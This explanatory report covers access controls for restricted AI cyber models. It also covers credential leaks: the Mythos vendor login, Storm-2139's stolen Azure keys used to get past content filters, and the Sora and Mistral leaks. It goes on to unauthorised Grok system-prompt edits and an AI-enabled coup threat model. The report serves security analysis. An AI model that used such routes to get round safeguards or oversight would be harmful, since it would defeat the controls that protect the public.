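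An identity check also doesn't prove who uses the account afterwards. Biometric Update distinguishes between identity proofing, which links a real person to an account, and the passkey that protects later logins. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, and existing users had until October 1, 2026 to do so. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication for Defense Access, and from December 15, 2026, it must resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details).

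### Evidence of a profession

Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work. According to Help Net Security, individual researchers can qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Red Team Access requires more, and Anthropic asks an in-house red team for proof of the company's security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It also asks for the names of the team and its leader, the approximate headcount, and evidence of the team's skill, which can be professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

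A penetration testing firm needs only an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Smaller firms that have none of these can still qualify, but they need a business registration at least one year old, public information about their services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

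Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes simple lies harder, but the accepted proofs vary in strength. An accreditation means an outside body has examined the firm, while a CVE credit shows that someone found and reported a flaw, which a skilled criminal could also do. Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone with the right documents, so a reviewer who notices something wrong may still reject an applicant.

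OpenAI may ask applicants about their cybersecurity capabilities, the work they want to do and the workspace they expect to use. It weighs these answers against the risks and considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee access to OpenAI's specialised models. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, that the extra information is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

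### Permission for a particular test

Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. The organisation gives this confirmation when it applies, as with the proof of authority for Specialized Access, which may be months before a specific test. A general authority to test power grids does not prove that a particular operator has agreed to a specific test.

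Penetration testing firms work mostly on other people's systems, so this gap matters most for them. Anthropic does not list the advance-approval confirmation among the evidence it wants from these firms. Instead, it requires a second application before a firm may use its access for customers. The firm must explain how its service works, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Only the firm's own staff may run the model, and they must review finished work before customers receive it. These rules prevent customers from steering the model directly, but they do not prove that a customer owns the system it wants tested.

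OpenAI's rules make users responsible for testing only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and treat dual-use work that exceeds this permission as abuse. The rules give OpenAI grounds to close an account after a violation, but they do not prevent a vetted user from misrepresenting the target.

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, may be the easiest place to introduce a real task check. The companies often publish a list of the systems that outsiders may test, and a developer could compare a request's target with that list. Private tests would require something else, such as confirmation from the client, which would slow down urgent work.

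### When the answer is unclear

Anthropic shares the review of Specialized Access applications with the US government. Its Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of heavy demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it during the review. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

Individuals who fail OpenAI's check have fewer options. They can try again if the system offers another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain it. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant described passing the Persona check and still being ineligible, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. OpenAI's support staff said they could not escalate the case. Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, described a verification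 process that kept failing and starting over in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*. Both applicants may well be entitled to access, but two complaints are too few to show how often automated checks refuse such people.

Mistakes can also affect users a company has already approved. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not promise to restore anyone's access.

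OpenAI has some reason to keep its checks secret, since a detailed explanation would also help impostors improve their next application. But this risk does not explain why no person can reconsider a refusal. Wybitul recommends temporary manual approval for legitimate users who cannot meet the formal requirements, and OpenAI's rules for individuals offer nothing similar.

### How many hostile accounts to expect

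Even a good check leaves some risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply for one account each, and 50 of them are impostors. If the check stops 90% of the impostors and approves every honest applicant, five impostors get in. If attackers then take over 0.1% of the 9,950 honest users' accounts in a year, they gain about ten accounts, so impostors and attackers together control about 15.

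In this example, account takeovers produce twice as many hostile accounts as false applications do. Improving the company's check to stop 99% of impostors would reduce the total from 15 hostile accounts to about 10.5. Keeping the original check but halving the rate of takeovers would reduce it to about 10. Takeovers have their own causes and remedies, so companies cannot rely on vetting alone.

Organisations with more users face a greater risk of account takeover. Red Team Access allows an organisation up to 75 approved users. If each user's login has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others, an organisation with 75 users has a 7% chance of losing at least one. Anthropic's limits on user numbers therefore reduce this risk as well as the number of approved users who could misuse the model themselves.

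A stricter check can also turn away honest applicants. If it rejected 2% of those in the example, it would turn away 199 of them while stopping 45 impostors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each impostor could do and how badly the rejected defenders need the model.

The number of hostile accounts can be written as:

*Hostile accounts = impostors × share that the check misses + honest accounts × takeover rate*

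The harm they can do also depends on the tier and on monitoring:

*Risk = hostile accounts × share of harmful work that the tier lets through × chance of not being caught in time*

As a rough illustration, the middle term can be Opus 5.5's success rate on CyScenarioBench, which was 8% under Defense Access and 68% under Red Team Access. If each tier has 15 hostile accounts and the company catches half of them in time, the formula gives 0.6 successful misuses under Defense Access and 5.1 under Red Team Access. Red Team Access would need fewer than two hostile accounts to carry no more risk than Defense Access. This is a strong argument for demanding more evidence from applicants for Red Team Access.

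The formula has several weaknesses. It assumes each hostile account makes only one attempt, but a real attacker would try again. If attempts were independent, an 8% success rate would give an attacker a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, though repeated blocks would also give the company more opportunities to notice the account. The terms also affect one another, since a more permissive tier attracts more determined impostors. Finally, the formula counts accounts rather than damage, and a single group such as GTG-1002 can attack dozens of organisations.

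The real numbers are hard to find because, although a company can count the impostors it rejects, one who gets in looks like any other customer until something goes wrong.

### The case for tying access to identity

GTG-1002's deception supports Wybitul's argument for checking something outside the conversation, because the group made its false claim within the conversation. Wybitul expects the case for verification to grow stronger as models improve, because the models' specialised knowledge will be worth more to both professionals and criminals.

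*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that developers often restrict a capability because it could be misused, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Attackers may still get a similar capability by using open models, stealing an advanced model or building their own. If defenders have to wait in the meantime, their systems become more exposed, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

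Under one proposal, developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. They would also consider how securely an applicant can use the model and how much other people rely on the applicant's work. A software supplier may deserve priority over a larger company because the supplier's repairs protect all of its customers.

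This is a better basis for access than identity alone, because a verified name does not show whether someone can keep an account secure. It also requires more judgement than checking whether a passport is genuine, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a hospital is more critical than a software library.

### Small firms and independent researchers

In the same proposal's example of managed access to a high-risk system, the think tank's researchers would restrict access for small businesses and the general public. They acknowledge that such controls may limit adoption. Small organisations often have the weakest defences, so a scheme that selects for good security can exclude those that need the most help.

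One remedy is to let an approved firm use the model on a small company's behalf. Anthropic allows this through managed services, in which the small company receives a report or repaired code without using the model. This may cost more than using the model directly, but the company doesn't have to pass the checks or secure the access.

It does little for independent researchers, whose work is finding flaws. Anthropic admits individuals, however strong their record, only to Defense Access, which does not allow exploit development. Anthropic describes this restriction as its current position, so it may change.

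One reason for the rule may be that most of the security requirements for Red Team Access assume an employer. They include company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks. An employer can also notice if an employee behaves strangely. But belonging to an organisation is a crude measure of trustworthiness. A researcher who sets up a company and earns a CVE credit in its name may be able to apply as a testing firm, while an equally skilled researcher without a company cannot.

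As an alternative, *Asymmetry by Design* includes a sample scheme that would give many independent security researchers access to dual-use capabilities, including exploit generation, under technical controls and monitoring. This would help open-source projects that cannot afford a professional red team. But it would also create many more accounts to protect, and each hostile account could do more harm at this level of access, so even the example's 0.1% takeover rate might be too high.

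### Who decides

Another objection is that the companies decide who may defend themselves. OpenAI answered it in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear and objective criteria, including identity verification, and said it would automate more of the process over time. It hoped to admit legitimate defenders of every size.

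This is a reasonable answer for the lower levels of access. An automated ID check does not favour famous companies and can handle thousands of applicants. But OpenAI still decides what counts as proof and which countries can take part, and Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI also judges whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is hardly an objective test. Automation can also make a wrong decision harder to challenge, as the complaints from rejected applicants suggest.

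Anthropic publishes more detail about the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access, which lets applicants prepare and outsiders criticise the rules. However, it alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government acts as a second reviewer for Specialized Access, but a power company outside the US may not want a foreign government to assess its application.

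Both companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI has Codex Security, a tool that finds and fixes flaws in code, so some of the security firms that apply to them are also competitors. *Asymmetry by Design* raises this conflict of interest and suggests that an independent body could accredit qualified cyber experts. It could also hear appeals and spare applicants from proving the same facts to every developer. But the body would have to be hard to deceive, because one false accreditation could open accounts at several companies.

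## Vendor accounts, stolen keys and leaked previews

A developer can check every applicant correctly and still lose track of who uses its model. An approved user may let other people in, a contractor's account may give more access than the work requires, and a thief may find a key that a customer left in public view. Four cases between January 2024 and April 2026 illustrate these routes. In three of them, outsiders used a model that stayed on a company's servers, and in the fourth they obtained a copy of the model, which the developer could not take back.

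### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it restricted the model to the partners in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous person familiar with the matter.

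SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials. The group found the model partly by using information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the forum was a Discord channel for gathering information on unreleased models, and its members guessed the model's web address from the format of Anthropic's addresses for other models.

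Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that attackers had compromised. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, which held material from AI developers as well as its recruits' personal details. A weakness in one supplier's software thus helped unauthorized users find a model at another company. This did not require Mercor to have access to Mythos, because the breach gave those users only information about where to look.

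Knowing Mythos's address should not have been enough to use it. A system that hosts several models has to check whether a login is genuine and whether its holder may use the particular model. If it checks only that the login is genuine, a contractor with a login for evaluating one Claude model can open another by entering its address. Kyars (2026), in a blog post about the incident, argues that Anthropic appears to have made a mistake of this kind. On this view, Anthropic tied permission too loosely to the vendor's environment or the evaluation account, so anyone already inside could use Mythos once they knew its address.

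That is an inference from press reports, since neither Anthropic nor the vendor has described the permissions. The contractor may have had permission to evaluate Mythos, which would make sharing the login the only failure, but that would not explain why the group had to search for the model.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. A spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its third-party vendor environments. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. The table separates the company's statements from those of the group and Bloomberg's source.

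| | Anthropic | The group or Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos Preview? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, from April 7 |
| How did they get in? | The report concerned a vendor's environment | With a contractor's credentials and information from the Mercor breach |
| How far did they get? | It had found no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment | They also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models |
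| What did they do? | No public statement | Simple tasks, but no cyberattacks |

The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that its members could use the model in April, but weaker evidence of how they used it, because they chose what to show. The only evidence for the claim about other unreleased models is the source's statement.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the tasks as harmless, such as building simple websites. SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided offensive cyber work to escape detection. If so, its restraint is not very reassuring, because a classifier that looks for cyberattacks would not block an intruder's request for a website. Anthropic would have had to notice something odd about the account itself.

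The access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published on April 23, cited a Bloomberg report that the group still had access. Anthropic has not said when the access ended or whether its own monitoring detected the group before Bloomberg asked. Its statement refers only to a report, which suggests that it learned of the problem from someone outside the company.

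Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was still under way and that the vendor's name was not public. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome since, so outsiders can't tell whether it cancelled one login, closed the vendor's whole environment or changed how it assigns permissions. The customer rules it introduced in October do not cover its own evaluation contractors, and Anthropic has not linked those rules to the April incident.

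### Was a leak inevitable?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people probably had access because Anthropic had admitted about 40 companies, and that each new member of the group made a leak more likely.

But if Bloomberg's source is right, the leak came from a contractor that Anthropic used to evaluate its models, not from a Glasswing company. Cutting the number of partners from 40 to ten would have left this route open. A company that wants to know how many people can reach a restricted model has to count its contractors and their staff along with its customers.

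Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model if "some random Discord online forum" could do so. That goes further than the evidence, because the group had a member with a working login and the incident does not show whether anyone else had one. It does suggest that an intelligence service might not have needed advanced hacking skills. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach needed only a contractor, an address pattern and a guess.

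The timing may also have helped. Anthropic had already left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, and Fortune used them to report the model's existence before the announcement. People who collect information about unreleased models therefore knew to look for it.

### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services using keys that belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through this service, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers had to meet eligibility criteria to use the service. Their software could then identify itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers. Anyone with a valid key can send requests as the customer, and Microsoft bills the customer for those requests.

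Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) said that members of the network had collected keys that customers had exposed in public sources. A key can be exposed this way when a programmer writes it into code and later publishes the code. In its complaint, Microsoft admitted that it did not know how the group had obtained all of the keys, but it alleged systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

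Some members of the network wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access at different prices, and the buyers used it to make images. Microsoft alleges that they made thousands of harmful ones, many of them sexual images of celebrities. It also identified three users who had got in without authorisation but did not seem to have made anything that broke its rules. As with the Mythos group, some people apparently wanted the access for its own sake or because someone else was paying.

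Microsoft's content filters still checked requests made with the stolen keys, and the users put considerable effort into getting past them. Microsoft lets some approved customers control their own filters and lets others switch off its abuse monitoring. Keys stolen from those customers would have given the thieves the same exemptions, but Microsoft does not allege that the group had any such keys.

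### From one stolen key to a lawsuit

According to a later account by Microsoft, its AI incident team discovered the misuse in late July 2024, when it found someone using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, about five months after it discovered the misuse, which may have started much earlier. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the operation depended on. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had revoked the criminals' access when it discovered the misuse. The misuse could still have continued after that, because cancelling a key doesn't stop the group from using other keys it has or can find.

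The seizure led some members of the network to email Microsoft's lawyers and blame their associates. One sender claimed that a single relay service had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the message but did not confirm the figure. The tips helped Microsoft name four defendants in February 2025, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. No court appears to have published a judgment on the allegations in Microsoft's complaint.

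Microsoft says it also fixed the weaknesses in its filters and helped the affected customers improve their security. Those customers had done nothing malicious, but their carelessness with keys had consequences for strangers.

The resale of AI access has continued since then. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who pool API keys and undercut the official prices. They get some of their supply by abusing free trials and using stolen credit cards. In a separate article on discounted access to Claude, Tom's Hardware reports that suppliers have recruited people in lower-income countries to pass Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks in person, so that others can use the accounts.

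Buyers in this market can't be sure what they are getting. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute, audited 17 resale services and found that many supplied a different model from the one they advertised. A model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's official version scored almost 84%. An advertisement for a restricted model is therefore poor evidence that the seller has it, which is one reason the live demonstration of Mythos was persuasive.

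### Artists open Sora to the public

Some people leak access openly and on principle. In 2024, OpenAI gave several hundred artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator, so they could suggest features and help improve its safeguards. On November 26, some of them opened that access to the public by posting it on Hugging Face, along with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

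The artists objected to doing unpaid testing for a company that investors valued at $150 billion. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024), they also resented needing OpenAI's approval before sharing each video. OpenAI responded that taking part was voluntary, but it would not confirm that the leak was genuine.

Digital Trends reports that the group built a web page that sent visitors' requests to Sora using the testers' authentication tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. Visitors could make videos without seeing the tokens or getting a copy of the model. The page worked for about three hours before either Hugging Face or OpenAI cut it off.

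OpenAI did not need any monitoring to discover this leak, because the artists announced it. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI apparently blocked Sora for all of its early users. This affected many people who had nothing to do with the leak. If a developer can identify the account behind a leak and takes the time to do so, it can close only that account. Otherwise it has to shut out everyone.

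### An early customer's employee leaks a Mistral model

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI developer. On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked the model. He said it was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

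The customer had received the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model themselves. Within days of the post, people had downloaded and adapted it, and Mistral had no control over their copies. The harm was limited because the model was old and Mistral had already released other models openly. Those limits would not have applied to a similar leak of Mythos, but Anthropic's partners used Mythos on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company and did not receive its weights.

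### Why nobody can recall leaked weights

A person with a leaked login has to send every request to servers run by the developer or its cloud host, so the company can refuse any request, even after answering earlier ones. Leaked weights remove that control, because a person who has them can run the model without sending requests to anyone.

| After a leak, can the developer ... | Leaked login or key | Leaked weights |
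|---|---|---|
| stop the outsider from using the model? | Yes, by cancelling the login or key | No |
| block harmful requests with a classifier? | Yes | No, because the outsider can run the model without one |
| see what the outsider does? | Yes, if it keeps logs | No |
| fix a jailbreak that someone finds later? | Yes | No, existing copies stay as they are |
| take back what the model has already produced? | No | No |

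The refusal training comes with the weights, but it offers little protection because an outsider can retrain the model to remove it. Lawyers can ask a website to delete its copy, though this does not affect copies on private computers. The main obstacle is the expensive hardware that the largest models need, which will stop most hobbyists but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

A leaked copy of a model also becomes less useful over time, because its capabilities stay fixed while developers release better models and software owners repair the flaws it could find. A leaked login may become more useful, since the outsider also gets any new model the developer adds to the account before noticing the leak.

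The last row of the table shows why leaked logins matter even though a developer can cancel them. In Anthropic's own testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. If the Discord group had used its two weeks of access to look for more, it could have kept the results after losing the login and used each flaw until someone fixed it. The harm a leaked login can do therefore depends on how quickly the developer cancels it, which took about three hours for Sora and at least two weeks for Mythos.

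### Measures against stolen credentials

One way to protect a login is to bind it to a device. The user's phone, computer or security key stores a secret that never leaves the hardware, so a thief who copies the password still cannot sign in without the device. The security keys that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak users work this way.

This kind of protection applies when a person signs in. Software that uses an API key usually just sends the key, as in the Storm-2139 case, and the key works from any computer unless the customer or the host restricts it, for example to the customer's own network. Neither Microsoft's complaint nor the published accounts of the Mythos case describe such a restriction. Device binding would also have done little to stop a contractor who signed in and let friends use the session.

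Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what they steal. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average if the customer replaces it every 90 days, but for only 30 minutes if it expires after an hour. Old code and old data breaches are also less useful to thieves, because most of the credentials in them will have expired.

When Microsoft filed its complaint, it was already advising customers to switch to Entra ID, its identity service, which issues temporary tokens instead of permanent keys, or else to replace their API keys regularly. But permanent keys were still the default for most Azure services, so customers had to make the change themselves, and those who left a key in public code probably wouldn't. A developer of restricted models could require temporary tokens, since it has far fewer customers to persuade and a stronger reason to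 insist.

Expiry does not help when the person sharing the access can renew it. The artists who shared access to Sora had valid accounts, and so did the contractor in the Mythos case, according to Bloomberg.

### Measures against shared or excessive access

Anthropic could give its unreleased models random, unguessable addresses. This would take little effort, and it would have made the Discord group's search harder. Kyars argues that it would miss the real problem, because many internal addresses are guessable and a proper permission check makes this harmless. The Storm-2139 case supports that view, since the group's software needed a customer's service address as well as a key, and the group obtained both. Addresses appear in code, logs and documents that many people can read, so they are likely to leak eventually. Anthropic has not said whether it changed its addresses after April.

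An audit of vendors would come closer to the cause. The developer would list every vendor account, compare the models each account can open with the models it needs, and use the account to try to open the ones it doesn't need. This test would have found the flaw that Kyars suspects, even if no one knew how the group got in. The developer would also need to ask what its vendors store about its systems and which tools they use, since the Mythos case was traced back through Mercor to LiteLLM. Such audits are common in corporate security, but Anthropic has not published any audit of the vendor involved or announced new checks on its contractors.

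Watermarks can help to trace a leak, though they don't prevent one. Microsoft attaches information about an image's origin, called Content Credentials, to the images its AI services make, and this helped investigators establish where many of the Storm-2139 images had come from. However, the group's software could remove this information.

A developer can instead mark the model itself, giving each customer a slightly different version, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, though he did not say whether this was how Mistral identified the customer. Such a mark may deter an employee from posting a model online, but it would do little to deter a spy who intends to keep the copy private, because the developer would never see that copy.

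## Company insiders

A developer's employees can reach a restricted model without a stolen key or a guessed web address because they work on it. Some of them can also change how the model answers everyone else, which customers can't do at any access tier. Red Team Access loosens Claude's safeguards for one organisation's testers, but an employee with the right permissions could loosen them for the public.

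### What staff can reach

System prompts are the easiest thing to change. These standing instructions are plain text, so an added sentence takes effect at once, without retraining the model. Business customers can write system prompts for their own products, but only staff can edit the one behind the developer's public chatbot.

Staff also control the safety classifiers' settings, including how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it and which accounts get looser treatment. An unauthorised change to these settings would be harder for outsiders to notice than a prompt edit, because ordinary answers would stay the same. In principle, an employee who could edit the list of approved accounts could give an acquaintance Specialized Access without an application or an ID check.

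Anyone who uses a helpful-only model for a purpose other than research faces no refusals, and no filter either if the developer runs it without classifiers. An employee who can copy the weights can keep a model permanently, but most staff do not need access to those files because they can use the model through an internal service. The large developers do not appear to publish how many employees have each kind of access.

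### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

The best-documented case of insiders changing a deployed model involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users of the social network X found a new instruction in the chatbot's system prompt, which xAI let users read. The instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

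*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had changed Grok's prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. He also said that Musk was not involved and that the system was working as it should. That last claim has some merit, since users caught the edit by reading the prompt. But one employee had been able to change the product for everyone without a colleague's agreement.

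The second edit was much more conspicuous. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated posts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one reply to a picture of a dog and another to a question about a baseball player. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern the same day, and other news outlets confirmed it. This time, people could detect the edit from Grok's answers. It might have lasted far longer if the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa.

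xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's code review to do so. It did not name the person or explain how they had got round the review. According to the statement, which IT-Online quotes at length, xAI would do three things:

1. Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
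2. Add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. Set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Both explanations come from xAI, and no outside body appears to have investigated. Both edits matched opinions Musk had expressed publicly, so some observers suspected the company had wanted them. Outsiders can't determine whether it did, but the answer affects which remedy would help. Stricter review restrains an employee who acts alone, but not one who follows orders from the people in charge of the review.

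### Whether the remedies held

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces this to an update that told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI blamed a code change that restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X.

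xAI did not blame a rogue employee for the July failure, so it reveals little about the new checks on prompt edits. It does reflect badly on the other two remedies. Sixteen hours is a long time for a team that is supposed to respond day and night, particularly when the offending posts are public. The published prompts were also incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a sentence xAI blamed for the problem did not appear anywhere in the history of those prompts. He attributed such gaps to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand.

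xAI later seems to have stopped publishing Grok's prompts. Its GitHub page showed changes to other projects in September 2026, but the company had last updated its prompt collection on November 18, 2025. Grok changes so often that its prompt is unlikely to have stayed the same for those ten months. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts for its chat products.

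Even a complete archive of prompts would show only one of the ways staff can steer a model. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or adjusted it in some other way. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

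Authorised edits can also have large effects. The New York Times found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions by July 11, 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Internal review protects the company from its employees, but users who want protection from the company need something else, such as a published prompt that they can trust.

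### The case for large-scale misuse

The Grok edits were crude, and anyone could see their results. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a graver danger, in which a few people have exclusive use of very capable AI systems that will do whatever they ask. They point out that in the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work without refusing would remove this check. The paper is about future systems and focuses more on the heads of companies and governments than on junior staff.

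For this kind of misuse to succeed on a large scale, four things must be true. The insiders must have a model that does not refuse them. That model must be well ahead of what everyone else can use and able to replace the work of many skilled people. Anyone with the power to stop the insiders must also fail to find out in time.

Developers already keep models that do not refuse. The open question is who can use them for work other than research, and how easily.

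There is also some evidence that companies have had capabilities no one else had, though so far only for short periods. Before April 7, 2026, only Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the model could write working exploits for the flaws it found without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Two months later the public had Fable 5, though with most of the hacking skills blocked, and OpenAI was supplying its own cyber models to vetted defenders. A lead of a few months is enough to build a private stock of software flaws. Taking over a country would probably require a much larger lead, which Davidson and his co-authors think could arise if AI begins to speed up its own development.

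The evidence that AI can replace many people is strongest for hacking. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, though the operators had to check its findings. Models have improved since then. But running an army or a ministry is very different from breaking into a handful of organisations, and there is no comparable record of AI doing that kind of work.

The hardest premise to test is whether anyone would find out in time. The public noticed the Grok edits because they changed the answers Grok gave publicly. An employee who privately uses a helpful-only model to search for software flaws leaves no public trace, so discovery depends on the developer's logs and on colleagues. For now, then, the argument better supports concern about serious cyberattacks by a handful of insiders than concern about coups.

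### What could stop an insider

The most obvious protection is for the developer to log every request to a helpful-only model, so that an employee who misuses it risks dismissal and prosecution. This works only if someone reads the logs and the employee cannot edit them or turn off logging. It is weakest against senior executives, who may be able to decide what the company records and who reviews it.

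If xAI's systems had enforced two-person approval, they would have stopped the February edit, because the employee consulted nobody. The May edit showed that a review rule is not enough if the software still accepts changes that skip review. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people, but its policy at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security was meant to withstand. The company has since rewritten that policy. Two-person approval also fails if the two people collude or one reports to the other.

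Whistleblowers can help where formal controls fail, because an executive may be able to change a log but can't easily control what every engineer on a large project knows or says. But the central point of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that this protection shrinks as AI takes over the engineers' work. If three people and a model can do what once took 50, far fewer people are in a position to report wrongdoing.

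Recorded cases are also few. There appears to be no public example of an employee using a helpful-only model to cause large-scale harm, and the two Grok edits, which xAI could reverse, led to offensive or misleading answers. This is somewhat reassuring, because these companies employ thousands of people and journalists watch them closely. But private misuse is not easy to detect, and models as capable as Mythos have not existed for long.

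### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the chapter covers insider risks and calls for adequate protection against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout a model's life. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the appropriate measures depend on the company's "Security Goal", which states the threats the company intends to withstand. A company that sets a modest goal therefore has less to do.

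According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), companies that sign the code also agree to include in a report on each model its system prompt and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, which can then compare the reported prompt with what users see. A report alone cannot reveal later edits to the prompt.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses companies' internal use of their models more directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that assesses catastrophic risk from this use, although they may redact parts of it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that they must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The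 summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for internal models, but legislators dropped this requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

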